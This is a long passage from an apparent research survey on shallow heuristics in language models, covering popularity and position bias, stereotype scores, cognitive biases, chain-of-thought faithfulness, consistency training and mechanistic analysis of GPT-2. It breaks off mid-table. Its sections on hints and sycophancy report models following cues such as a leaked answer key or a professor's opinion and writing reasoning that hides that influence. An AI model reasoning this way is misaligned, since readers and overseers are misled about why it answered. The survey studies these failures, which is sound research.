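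The "none of the above" version gives a cleaner test because all three named options are wrong, so knowing the answer gives no reason to choose one name over another. The models chose the most popular name 34% of the time and "None of the above" 11% of the time, which leaves about 27.5% for each of the two obscure names. This modest preference for the popular name could partly reflect plausibility, since GPT-4o rated popular candidates as slightly more plausible.

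In this version, the correct option has a popularity of 0 and the most popular name has a popularity of 1, so the popularity gap is an upper limit on how often a model chose that name. On EntityQuestions, the limit was 29% for the 0.5B Qwen2.5 model, 34% for the 7B model and 27% for the 32B model, compared with 33%, 31% and 29% for an even split among the three names. So Qwen2.5 showed little preference for the most famous name at any of these sizes, and no clear trend with size. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, the limit for the 7B model was 48%, so it could have had a stronger preference there.

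Abdallah and colleagues also tested commercial models from 2024 and 2025 on MuSiQue. The popular trap lowered accuracy from 65.1% to 58.7% in Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 62.8% to 55.4% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 70.1% to 64.5% in o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The correlations for the commercial and reasoning models ranged from −0.41 to −0.65 and were weaker than those for the open models. A loss of accuracy is better evidence of a popularity bias than the correlation, but these results contain an error. The paper reports that Claude was right 58.7% of the time and chose from the more popular half 50.5% of the time. These figures add up to more than 100%, which is impossible when the correct answer is always the least popular option.

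The same design makes the proposed remedy, PopDebias, look better than it is. PopDebias lowers the probability of popular options, much as PriDe corrects for letters. It raised average accuracy from 43.8% to 75.8% in the popular trap, where always choosing the most obscure option would have scored 100%. With random wrong options, it raised average accuracy by 7.2 points.

### Which river is longer?

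A question such as "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" allows a better test, because the researcher can also ask the model for each river's length. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used this test on ten models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. It covered ten kinds of comparison, including building height, city population and pepper heat. Each pair appeared in both orders and in six wordings, three asking for the larger item and three for the smaller.

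The models' direct comparisons often contradicted the numbers they had given for the two items. Ranking the items by a model's own numbers was substantially more accurate than asking the model to compare them directly. The smallest models compared pairs barely better than chance. Larger models did better, but not always because their numbers were more accurate. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave more accurate numbers than some much larger models and still made worse comparisons.

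Lehmann and colleagues looked for three cues that might explain the errors: popularity (again based on page views), the order of the two names, and co-occurrence. Co-occurrence is how closely a name is associated with words such as "longest" as opposed to "shortest". They measured it with word embeddings, which represent words as vectors based partly on the words that appear near them in text.

Fame and size often go together, because the tallest mountain is famous for being the tallest. A model that chose the famous mountain could be using either its fame or its height. The researchers therefore selected a balanced set of pairs in which each cue pointed to the right answer half the time, independently of the other cues and of whether the model's own numbers were right. They then calculated a risk ratio for each cue:

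risk ratio = accuracy when the cue favours the right answer / accuracy when it favours the wrong one.

For order, they reported the ratio in the direction each model favored. Order was the strongest of the three cues in every model. In Qwen3-1.7B its ratio was almost 2, so the model was nearly twice as likely to be right when the correct item was in its preferred position. The ratio was about 1.1 to 1.25 for popularity and 1.05 to 1.15 for co-occurrence, and both effects appeared at all sizes. The ratio for the model's own numbers grew with size, to about 1.5 in the largest models.

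These ratios cannot be compared between models, as Lehmann and colleagues warn. A model that is right 50% of the time when a cue points to the wrong answer can reach a ratio of 2, while one that is right 80% of the time cannot exceed 1.25. The ratios can be compared between cues within a model. Even at 32 billion parameters, the order of the names mattered more than their fame, which contradicts the idea that large models keep only the cues that depend on meaning.

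The researchers then tested how well the cues alone could predict a model's choices. They fitted a logistic regression, which can be written as

log-odds of choosing the first item = a + b × (first is more popular) + c × (first is closer to "longest").

Each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, and the constant a captures any preference for the first or second position. For the smallest models, the regression predicted the choices better than the models' own numbers. For larger models the numbers predicted better, although the regression remained competitive. The regression had an advantage because the researchers fitted it to each model's choices, while a rule of following the numbers has no parameters to fit. It can also succeed partly by tracking knowledge, wherever famous items really are larger.

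To find out when models use their knowledge, Lehmann and colleagues compared answers that matched the model's own numerical estimates but contradicted the regression with answers that did the reverse. In 32B models, the gap between the two estimated values was about 0.79 standard deviations larger in the first group than in the second, compared with 0.04 in 1B models. The large models' estimates were also more accurate and more stable across wordings when the models followed them. The paper reports that models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were not selective in this way and relied on shortcuts even where their knowledge was good.

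Lehmann and colleagues interpret this as a choice between strategies, and suggest that larger models are developing a kind of metacognition. The threshold account offers a simpler explanation. Suppose a model adds the evidence from its numbers to the effect of the cues, without choosing between them. Its numbers add w to the log-odds of picking the longer river for each doubling in length, and a cue against that river subtracts 1. In this invented example, w is 2 in the large model and 0.3 in the small one.

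| Pair of rivers | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| One is twice as long | 2 − 1 = 1, follows its numbers | 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, follows the cue |
| One is 20% longer | 0.53 − 1 = −0.47, follows the cue | 0.08 − 1 = −0.92, follows the cue |

The large model applies the same sum to both pairs, and the cue is equally strong in both models, but the large model seems to rely on its knowledge only when that knowledge is decisive. The data cannot distinguish using the same sum from choosing a strategy, but they show that the growing influence of knowledge explains much of the improvement with size. Asking Qwen3 models to reason first also brought their choices closer to their numbers.

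### Stereotypes in ambiguous questions

The Salamandra models are the strongest apparent case of heuristics shifting from format to content. Their position and majority-label biases fell with size and instruction tuning. Their developers also tested them on BBQ, which measures social stereotypes. A typical ambiguous question might say that an older and a younger colleague both tried a new program, then ask who struggled with it. The right answer is "unknown". A second version adds a sentence that makes the answer clear.

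For the ambiguous questions, the developers calculated

stereotype score = (stereotyped answers − counter-stereotyped answers) / all ambiguous questions.

The first three columns below come from the *Salamandra Technical Report*. The last one is a rough correction explained after the table.

| Salamandra model | Chose "unknown" on ambiguous questions | Stereotype score | Accuracy on clear questions | Corrected score |
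|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B base | 3% | 0.02 | 54% | 0.25 |
| 7B base | 3% | 0.08 | 79% | 0.14 |
| 2B instruct | 2% | 0.04 | 67% | 0.12 |
| 7B instruct | 4% | 0.15 | 92% | 0.18 |

The score rose with size and tuning. A version of the test adapted for Spain showed a similar pattern, with scores of 0.01 for the 2B base model and 0.22 for the 7B instruct model. The developers conclude that the more capable models rely more on stereotypes when answering these questions.

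The scores are misleading in comparisons with models that answer "unknown" more often. The models here almost always named one of the two people, so the test became a forced choice. Among those answers, the 7B instruct model chose the stereotyped person about 58% of the time and the 2B base model about 51%. A model that answered "unknown" 90% of the time and chose the stereotyped person the other 10% would score only 0.10, even though it chose the stereotyped person every time it named someone. Salamandra's instruct models had no preference training, which might have taught them to abstain.

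A low stereotype score can also come from poor reading. The 2B base model answered 54% of the clear questions correctly, barely above the 50% expected from picking one of the two people at random. If it could barely work out which person a question was about, it had little opportunity to express a stereotype. The four models rank in the same order by accuracy on the clear questions and by stereotype score.

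The last column corrects for this. If a model never answers "unknown" and guesses whenever it doesn't use the text, twice its accuracy minus one estimates the share of questions on which the text determines its choice. Dividing the stereotype score by that share removes most of the sevenfold rise. The figure for the 2B base model is very uncertain, because rounding alone could put it between about 0.17 and 0.36. Some increase may remain between the 2B and 7B instruct models.

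On the clear questions, the 7B instruct model was only 2 points more accurate when the correct answer fitted the stereotype than when it did not. A clear statement in the text probably gives the correct answer a large margin, so a lean toward the stereotype that could decide an ambiguous question has little effect.

### A new heuristic or a newly exposed one

Two different histories could produce Salamandra's rising scores. The heuristic could have changed form, so that a model which once answered by position now answers by stereotype. Or the stereotype could have influenced the small model all along, on the few questions where a cruder habit did not decide the answer first. This invented example shows the second history:

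| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers chosen by position alone | 80% | 10% |
| Answers influenced by content | 20% | 90% |
| Split of those answers, stereotyped to counter-stereotyped | 60 to 40 | 60 to 40 |
| Stereotype score | 0.04 | 0.18 |

If the order of the options is balanced, answers chosen by position cancel out in the score. Both models lean equally towards the stereotype, but the large model's score is more than four times as high. A developer who looked only at the scores would wrongly conclude that scale had created the bias.

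Removing the small model's position bias, for instance by averaging its log-odds over both orders of the options, would distinguish the two histories. A heuristic that was there all along should then appear at close to full strength, while one that arose with scale should still be missing. Lehmann and colleagues' balanced comparisons come close to this test because they separate the effect of order from that of popularity. Their small models already preferred famous names, which fits the first history better than the second. The corrected scores for Salamandra also favor the first history, but they are too rough to be conclusive.

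### Reasoning biases and the base model

Post-training could also create a content heuristic that size alone would not produce. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) compared pretrained models with their tuned versions on three human biases. In the decoy effect, adding an inferior option makes a similar but better option more attractive. The certainty effect is an excessive preference for a sure outcome over a risky one. Belief bias is judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable rather than whether it follows from the premises. The tuned models often showed stronger biases, which suggested that instruction tuning was one source of them.

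In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested that explanation by swapping the tuning data between two models. They tuned OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B on both Tulu-2, a collection of conversations, and Flan, a collection of language tasks, with three random seeds for each of the four combinations. Models tuned on the same data should have similar biases if the tuning data determined them, whereas models from the same base should if the base model did.

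The researchers scored each tuned model on 32 biases. Most scores compared a neutral prompt with one containing a cue. To test anchoring, for example, they asked how much the model would allocate to some purpose, with or without first asking whether it would allocate more than 74%. The difference between the answers gave a score from −1 to 1, with positive values for the human-like bias. The 32 scores formed a profile of the model.

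Profiles grouped more clearly by base model than by tuning data. On the silhouette score, where 1 means well-separated groups and 0 means overlapping ones, grouping by base model gave 0.104, grouping by tuning data gave 0.028, and random groups gave 0.014. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B models that other developers had tuned on two shared datasets showed the same pattern. But 0.104 is a low score, so the base model does not explain most of the variation. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, so the result does not isolate the effect of the pretraining text.

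Calling the biases "planted in pretraining" could suggest that base models already display them. In three cases that the paper reports in detail, they mostly did not:

| Bias | OLMo: base | OLMo: tuned | T5: base | T5: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

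These are the original developers' tuned versions. Tuning moved the scores far from zero, and for two of the biases it moved them in opposite directions in the two models. After the swap, most OLMo models still had negative scores on those two biases, and most T5 models still had positive ones. Tuning therefore seems to have brought out a tendency whose direction already depended on the base model. The two papers' findings are compatible, because a bias can appear after tuning without being in the tuning data. As with Salamandra, a base model's score near zero might also mean only that it could not yet do the task.

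The experiment has limits. Itzhak and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Across the 32 biases, the average scores of their retrained models correlated only moderately with those of the original tuned models (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5). Some individual biases also changed considerably between random seeds, so with only one tuned model to compare, a researcher could easily mistake chance for an effect of the data.

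Other evidence suggests that content heuristics do not persist as models improve. *Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), a review of psychological experiments on language models, cites several studies in which human-like biases were frequent in one generation of models and had largely disappeared in the next. If such biases only became visible as models grew more competent, they should have become more common instead. However, biases could appear at one stage of improvement and disappear at a later one. A very weak model would answer a reasoning puzzle almost at random, a better one would tend to give the intuitive wrong answer, and a still better one would solve the puzzle.

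Hagendorff and colleagues offer two less flattering explanations for the disappearance. The puzzles were designed to be hard for people and may have become too easy for the models. The training data may also have included the puzzles and their solutions, and a model that has memorised the answer to one puzzle could still make the same mistake on an unfamiliar one. New test material reduces that risk. Itzhak and colleagues' main benchmark has 200 scenarios for each of 30 biases, but they ran it on models with 7 to 11 billion parameters, so their results cannot show whether the biases persist in much larger models.

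## What reasoning before answering changes

Most of the tests so far asked models to answer immediately. Many current models first write a chain of thought, a passage of step-by-step reasoning. A prompt such as "Let's think step by step" can get an ordinary chat model to write one. Reasoning models do so without being prompted, and some developers let users turn this "thinking mode" on and off.

With a chain of thought, a model reaches its answer in two stages. It writes one of many possible chains, then chooses an answer in light of that chain:

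p(answer | prompt) = sum over chains of p(chain | prompt) × p(answer | prompt and chain).

A cue can change either factor. In the invented radiator example used earlier to explain PriDe, the model favours "heat" over "light" by 0.41 in log-odds, but a bias of 1.10 towards the letter A makes it choose "light" when "light" is option A. If the model first writes a chain of reasoning that ends with "a radiator gives off heat", the lead of "heat" might grow to 8. The bias would still be 1.10, but that would no longer be enough to change the answer.

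A user's guess can influence the answer earlier, while the model is writing its chain of thought. If "I think the answer is light" raises the share of chains that conclude "light" from 10% to 60%, the model will answer "light" about 60% of the time, and each of those answers may also have a lead of 8. A large lead at the end of a chain of thought is therefore poor evidence that the model resisted a cue.

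The answer doesn't always depend on the written steps. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) found that errors in the early steps of a chain of thought carried through to the answer in 33.5% of cases, and the model bypassed them in 37.2%. Errors in late steps carried through in 22.5% of cases, and the model bypassed them in 53.9%. Late errors have fewer remaining steps to affect, but the paper identifies task difficulty as the main factor, with errors spreading more often on harder tasks.

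### Option order after step-by-step reasoning

Li and colleagues repeated their English MMLU test, this time asking the models to think step by step. The table shows each model's spread in accuracy across the four positions, in points.

| Model | Direct answer | Step by step | Step by step, five worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
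| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

The step-by-step prompt reduced the spread in six of the eight models. GPT-5.2 did not improve, and with five worked examples its spread rose to 8.1 points. DeepSeek-V3.2 got worse without examples. With about 14,000 questions, chance alone would produce a spread of less than one point, so these exceptions are probably real.

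With reasoning, spread also fell more consistently as model size increased. Across the seven models with known sizes, the rank correlation between size and spread was −0.36 for direct answers and −0.85 for step-by-step answers. Without the 1.7B model, the step-by-step correlation was still −0.75. Seven models are too few for a firm conclusion, but larger models may be better at producing a chain of reasoning that settles the answer.

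Part of the improvement could come from the models solving more questions, since the spread shrinks as the share of guesses falls. For this to explain the whole drop, reasoning would have to eliminate two thirds of Qwen3-1.7B's guesses and over three quarters of Qwen3-235B's. Li and colleagues do not report margins, so we can't tell from their results whether the preference for a letter became weaker.

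They also tested the thinking modes of DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4. Thinking made V3.2's accuracy more even across the four options. V4 had little room to improve on its step-by-step results, and its accuracy fell slightly in thinking mode. With 20 documents, both models' accuracy was more even across positions in thinking mode.

To find out why, the researchers examined 65 questions on which V3.2 did better with thinking. In 38% of them, the version without thinking failed to reconcile conflicting documents, and in another 28% it overlooked the most relevant document. Some of these gains may have little to do with position, because the researchers included any question where thinking raised the total score over all five positions. Li and colleagues conclude that thinking models are nearly immune to position bias, a broad claim to base on two models from one developer.

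The result is also mainly about English. The large spreads in other languages, described earlier, came from step-by-step answers. The study has no direct-answer results to compare them with, so reasoning could have reduced or increased those spreads.

### Choices with no answer to derive

A chain of thought helps less when no option is correct. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) had four models make economic choices and fitted a statistical model with a term for position bias, where zero means no bias.

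| Model | Position bias, direct | Position bias, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.17 | 2.63 |
| Ministral-3-8B-Instruct | 0.38 | 1.52 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 0.72 | 2.13 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.31 | −1.14 |

Reasoning made the bias larger in all four models and reversed its direction in Qwen3-8B. It also generally made choices more deterministic, so part of the increase could be a change of scale, like the larger logits that follow post-training. But a change of scale can't explain Qwen's reversal.

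A model that writes a multiple-choice question also has to choose where to put the correct answer. Tang and colleagues found that the thinking version of Qwen3-30B spread correct answers across positions slightly more evenly than the ordinary version. But DeepSeek's reasoning model still scored above 0.85 out of a possible 1.5 for unevenness on news articles.

### Reasoning that fits the cue

Turpin and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that a cue in the prompt can influence a model's answer through its chain of thought. In one experiment, the answer to every example in a few-shot prompt was option A, and models then wrote reasoning that justified A on a new question. In another, the user suggested an answer, and the models argued for it. Their reasoning did not mention either cue.

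Chua, Rees and colleagues give an example from GPT-3.5 in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. Without a cue, the model generated an argument that oil spills usually reduce the supply of nutrients, which supported option A. With a cue towards B, it generated an argument that oil breaks down and adds nutrients. Each argument is coherent, so a reader who saw only one would have no obvious reason to suspect a cue. In a manual check of MMLU responses under such cues, 27.2% of GPT-3.5's chains of thought were coherent arguments for the wrong answer that the cue favoured.

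Such cases show that reasoning can follow a cue, but reasoning may still reduce how often a cue changes the answer. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared direct and step-by-step answers to about 3,100 questions with known answers. The cue was either a user's guess or a Stanford professor's suggestion, and it always favoured a wrong option. The table covers questions that the model answered correctly without the cue.

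| Model | User's guess: direct | User's guess: reasoning | Professor: direct | Professor: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38% | 8% | 84% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | 25% | 51% | 18% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 14% | 50% | 23% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32% | 24% | 77% | 44% |
| o3-mini | 5% | 1% | 22% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 17% | 16% | 25% |

Five of the six models followed the cue less often when they reasoned, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed it more often. The comparison means less for o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model whose internal reasoning users cannot switch off. All six models followed the cue more often on questions where their original answer was wrong, as we would expect if those answers had smaller margins. They were also easier to sway on matters of opinion.

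Feng and colleagues then divided each chain of thought from the three open models into ten parts and used the model's internal state to estimate the logit of its original answer minus that of the suggested one. As the chain progressed, this difference rose when reasoning corrected a flip and fell when the model ended up following the cue. They conclude that the cue's effect develops during reasoning and is not fixed when the model reads the prompt. Some of this drift is inevitable because the researchers grouped the chains by their final answers, but a gradual drift still suggests that the middle steps contribute to the outcome.

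The text often gave little sign of these changes. Most chains that avoided the suggested answer neither mentioned the suggestion nor gave that option extra attention. Among chains that ended with the suggested answer to a factual question, the most common pattern was for the reasoning to support another answer, or none, and the conclusion to abruptly adopt the suggestion. On matters of opinion, the models more often listed only the advantages of the suggested option.

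### Following a hint and mentioning it

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters on 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question without a hint, then with each of six hints towards the same wrong option. Five hints were sentences or tags in the prompt, and the sixth moved the wrong option to A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether its reasoning openly depended on the hint.

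The first and last columns of figures below come from Young's counts, divided by the 5,976 runs for each hint.

| Hint | Switched to the hinted answer | Share of switches that acknowledged the hint | Switched without acknowledging it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key obtained without permission | 54% | 79% | 11% |
| Answer an automatic grader expects | 47% | 78% | 11% |
| Professor's opinion | 34% | 54% | 16% |
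| Answer key in the question's metadata | 26% | 70% | 8% |
| Claim that the model chose it before | 11% | 36% | 7% |
| Wrong option moved to A | 3% | not judged | not judged |

Moving the wrong option to A had by far the smallest effect, which agrees with the small English spreads that Li and colleagues found after reasoning. The other hints are presented as revealing the right or expected answer, so reasoning about them can lead a model to use them. The first hint also included an instruction to use the information, so models that followed it were partly doing as instructed.

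How often models switch answers without acknowledging the professor's opinion depends heavily on how acknowledgement is defined. Sonnet 4 classified 54% of switches after the professor's opinion as acknowledging it. A second method, which began with a search for phrases such as "the professor said", gave 97%. Models thus nearly always mentioned the professor, but in many cases Sonnet 4 did not find that their reasoning depended on the opinion. In earlier tests by Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in only 39% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 25%. Young found 75% for DeepSeek-R1 and suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition and updates to the model could explain the difference.

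Model size explained little of the variation in acknowledgement (R² = 0.07). More accurate models were also not consistently less likely to follow the hints. OLMo-3-7B-Think answered 67.7% of the plain questions correctly and switched to the hinted answer in 26.3% of runs. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think was more accurate, at 73.3%, but switched in 34.0%. If the larger model had larger margins, the hints must also have affected it more, perhaps because it was better at recognizing how to use them.

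Readers who see only the final reply miss much of this influence. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint changed the answer of one of 12 open reasoning models. In 55.4% of these cases, the model mentioned the hint in its thinking but not in its reply, and in 11.8% it mentioned the hint in neither. Young interprets the gap between thinking and reply as systematic suppression, but a short reply leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Researchers also dispute whether failing to mention a hint shows that the reasoning is unfaithful, as the title of *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability? Chain-of-Thought Can Be Faithful without Hint Verbalization* (2025) indicates.

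Some cues still influence models that reason before answering. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) compared four models with thinking on and off. In both modes, the models favoured sources that sounded methodical and gave sources with impossible statistics almost the same weight as sources with valid ones. Reasoning could have exposed the impossible numbers, but it did not improve the models' judgement of them.

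### Training a model to ignore the cue

Bias-augmented consistency training tries to make a model reason in the same way with and without a cue. Chua and colleagues first had GPT-3.5 write a chain of thought for a plain question. They then added a user's suggestion in favour of a randomly chosen option, and trained the model to produce the original chain in response to the new prompt. If x is a prompt with the cue and y is the response to the plain prompt, training minimises

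loss = −sum over examples of log p(y | x).

The training target is the model's own response, so the method doesn't require correct answers. The user's suggestion is sometimes right, so the model doesn't learn to avoid whatever the user suggests. The researchers trained the model on 10,000 such pairs, half of them with reasoning. To preserve the model's general abilities, they also trained it on 10,000 ordinary instructions. A control model had the same amount of training on its own responses to plain prompts.

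They then tested nine cues on new tasks. For most cues, they measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer with the cue than without it. For "Are you sure?" and the order of two responses, they measured how often the answer changed.

| Cue | Before training | Control | After consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's suggested answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
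| "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Fabricated earlier answer | 33% | 32% | 25% |
| Example with a wrong label | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Black square beside the answer | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| Examples that judge bets by their outcomes | 34% | 33% | 25% |
| Irrelevant fact about an option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Order of two responses | 51% | 48% | 49% |

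The effect of the cue used in training fell by 86%. The average effect of the other eight cues fell from 43% to 27%. It fell to 38% in the control model, which had extra training without cues, so about a third of the improvement on those eight came from the extra training alone.

Order bias barely changed. Chua and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to ignore text that favours an answer, whereas order adds no text. The method also needs a version of the prompt without the cue, which is impossible here because a list of options always has an order. Training also did not make answers more consistent when the researchers paraphrased the questions. The new resistance therefore transferred to several related cues, but not to irrelevant features in general.

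Training a model to ignore a user can also make it less accurate when the user's words matter. On tasks that required the model to repeat a user's mistake, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) describes a similar limit in its title: the model follows cues less but doesn't learn which ones deserve attention. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found the same problem with other ways of reducing deference.

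A later version of the method works on the model's internal state instead of its text. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compared the two. According to *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), both versions reduced sycophancy by similar amounts, but training on text protected better against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training. The 2026 paper also cites evidence that consistency training can worsen a model's existing misalignment. This is a plausible risk for any method that uses a model's own responses as the training target.

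### When longer reasoning gives a distractor more influence

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which more reasoning made models' answers worse. This suggests that reasoning does not always replace shallow heuristics with an answer derived from the question. In one prompt, they mention an apple and an orange, add irrelevant mathematical statements, and ask how many fruits there are, to which the answer is always two.

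Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning. Its accuracy dropped to 85–90% as its reasoning grew longer, and to about 80% when the distractors were code. Its reasoning often turned to the simple answer and then back to the distractors. OpenAI's o3 was more stable with mathematical distractors, and more reasoning helped it when the distractors were code.

The researchers told the model how much to reason in one test, and in another they sampled five responses to each question and ranked them by length. With five distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest responses to 30% in its longest, but it did not drop when the researchers told the model how much to reason. R1 may have written more because its reasoning had already gone wrong, in which case the extra length did not cause the errors. The evidence that longer reasoning lowers accuracy is stronger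 for Claude, whose accuracy fell in both tests.

This problem can also make reasoning look better than it is. In *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values affect their estimates, longer reasoning was associated with less bias in Claude Opus 4.7 on 8 of 9 questions. But most models reasoned for longer when their first estimate fell on the side of a threshold that their values disfavoured. Such a first estimate could therefore have led to both the longer reasoning and the lower bias.

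Familiar wording can act as a cue. Gema and colleagues disguised trivial questions as famous puzzles. One question describes the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 often recognised the puzzle and tried to apply its complicated solution. They did worse when told to reason for longer. Adding distractors raised o3's accuracy, probably because they made the puzzle harder to recognise.

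In a third task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, which were plausible but less useful predictors. Giving the model eight or sixteen examples with known grades largely corrected this, because it could compare a new student with similar ones.

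Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose failures, so the results don't show how often longer reasoning does harm in ordinary use. The models kept their high accuracy on standard arithmetic tests, including one with irrelevant information. Accuracy also declined little with longer reasoning on tasks where larger models had done worse than smaller ones. Making a model larger can therefore affect a heuristic differently than making the model reason longer.

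### Consistent answers and the missing measurement

Even a model with high average accuracy can change its answer when a tester repeats or slightly alters a question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

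Ordinary errors can account for a drop of this size. Four independent answers that are each right 97% of the time will all be right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The questions are also harder for models than typical easy questions, because each group started from a question that at least one model had got wrong. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with errors on text and symbols.

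The benchmark doesn't isolate a cue, so its inconsistent answers don't measure shallow heuristics. But they suggest that a small spread after reasoning, such as Qwen3-235B's 2.7 points, could hide many individual flips that cancel out.

Reasoning removes much of the visible effect of option order in English. With hints and opinions, it often reduces the number of flips, but the model can give a plausible argument that hides the cause of those that remain. None of these studies measured how the margin and the push change with model size when models reason first. The logits of the final letter would be little help in measuring this, because the reasoning has usually settled the answer by then.

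A tester could instead sample many chains for each question, with and without the cue, and compare their conclusions. In the radiator example, the user's guess lowered the share of chains that concluded "heat" from 90% to 40%. The log-odds fell from 2.20 to −0.41, a drop of 2.6. If a model almost always reaches the same conclusion, measuring the change would take hundreds of samples per question.

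## How models choose an answer letter internally

When a model answers a multiple-choice question without a chain of thought, it has to find the right option and then produce its letter, a step researchers call symbol binding. A preference for "A" could come from poor binding, or from a component that raises the logit of "A" regardless of the options' content. Researchers can rarely distinguish these causes from the model's answers alone, so several teams have looked for the components involved.

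### Three tools and what they can prove

To compute its logits, a model rescales the running total of its components' outputs and multiplies it by a vector for each possible token. If u(A) is the vector for "A", then

logit(A) = u(A) · (initial state + sum of all component outputs) / scale.

Vocabulary projection, also known as the logit lens, takes the model's internal state after each layer and converts it into token scores the way the model normally does after its last layer. This shows which token would score highest if the model stopped at that layer. The method can miss information that later layers use but that does not yet resemble an output token, and it doesn't show what caused the answer.

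Logit attribution applies the formula to one component at a time. The logit is a sum, so each component contributes its own share, provided the scale stays fixed. A component affects the choice by raising or lowering one letter's logit relative to the others, so one that adds 2 to every letter's logit has no effect. Attribution covers only this direct contribution and leaves out any influence a component has through later components.

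Activation patching tests whether a component's output affects the model's answer. A researcher might run the radiator question once with "heat" at A and once with "heat" at B, then copy one component's output from the second run into the first. If the answer changes from A to B, that output carries information that can determine the answer. If the answer doesn't change, the component may still matter, because other components can compensate. Researchers can also edit a model's weights directly, but a large enough edit can force almost any answer, even if the edited part normally has little influence.

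### GPT-2's preference for "A"

Li and Gao (2024), in *Anchored Answers*, used projection, attribution and editing on the four sizes of GPT-2, a family of base models that OpenAI released in 2019. They kept only questions whose correct answer was not A, so answering A was always a mistake. They also made questions and options from random words, so these questions had no correct answer. The table shows how often each model answered A.

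| Model | ARC Challenge (4 options) | Everyday knowledge (5 options) | Logic puzzles (3 options) | Random words (2 to 5 options) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (124M) | 55% | 35% | 63% | 65% |
| Medium (355M) | 92% | 82% | 94% | 82% |
| Large (774M) | 98% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| XL (1.5B) | 70% | 98% | 17% | 100% |

The preference grew stronger from Small to Large on every test, but it was weaker in XL than in Large on every test except the random words. So size alone does not predict the bias, even within one model family.

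Attribution pointed to attention heads in the later layers. In GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, the main ones were head 1 in layer 8 (L8H1) and head 8 in layer 10 (L10H8), counting from zero. In an example with two options, both heads attended more to "A" than to the correct "B".

MLP layers also favoured "A". The output of an MLP layer is a weighted sum of vectors,

output = k₁v₁ + k₂v₂ + k₃v₃ + …

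The weights k depend on the prompt, but the value vectors v are fixed after training. Li and Gao projected individual value vectors into the vocabulary and found that one in layer 34 of GPT-2 Large mainly promoted "A" and "An". In GPT-2 Medium, a vector in layer 20 promoted "a", "an" and "another", and in GPT-2 Small, one in layer 9 promoted "The", "This", "A", "There" and "It".

The vectors in the two smaller models seem to reflect patterns in English prose more than a rule for answering tests. A sentence after "Answer:" could easily begin with "The" or "A", and the article "A" can be the same token as the label. Another vector in GPT-2 Medium promoted "first", "1" and "Firstly", which would fit a preference for the first position instead. The experiment can't distinguish a preference for the token "A" from a preference for the first position, because "A" always labelled the first option.

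### An edit that supplies the answer

To reduce the bias, Li and Gao changed a single value vector in each model:

new v = v − u(A) + λ × u(correct letter), with λ = 8.

The edit was tested on questions the model had wrongly answered A, so accuracy before the edit was zero. The table gives accuracy on ARC Challenge for each model's main vector (for XL, one in layer 38) and results for smaller values of λ.

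| Model | λ = 8 | λ = 4 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
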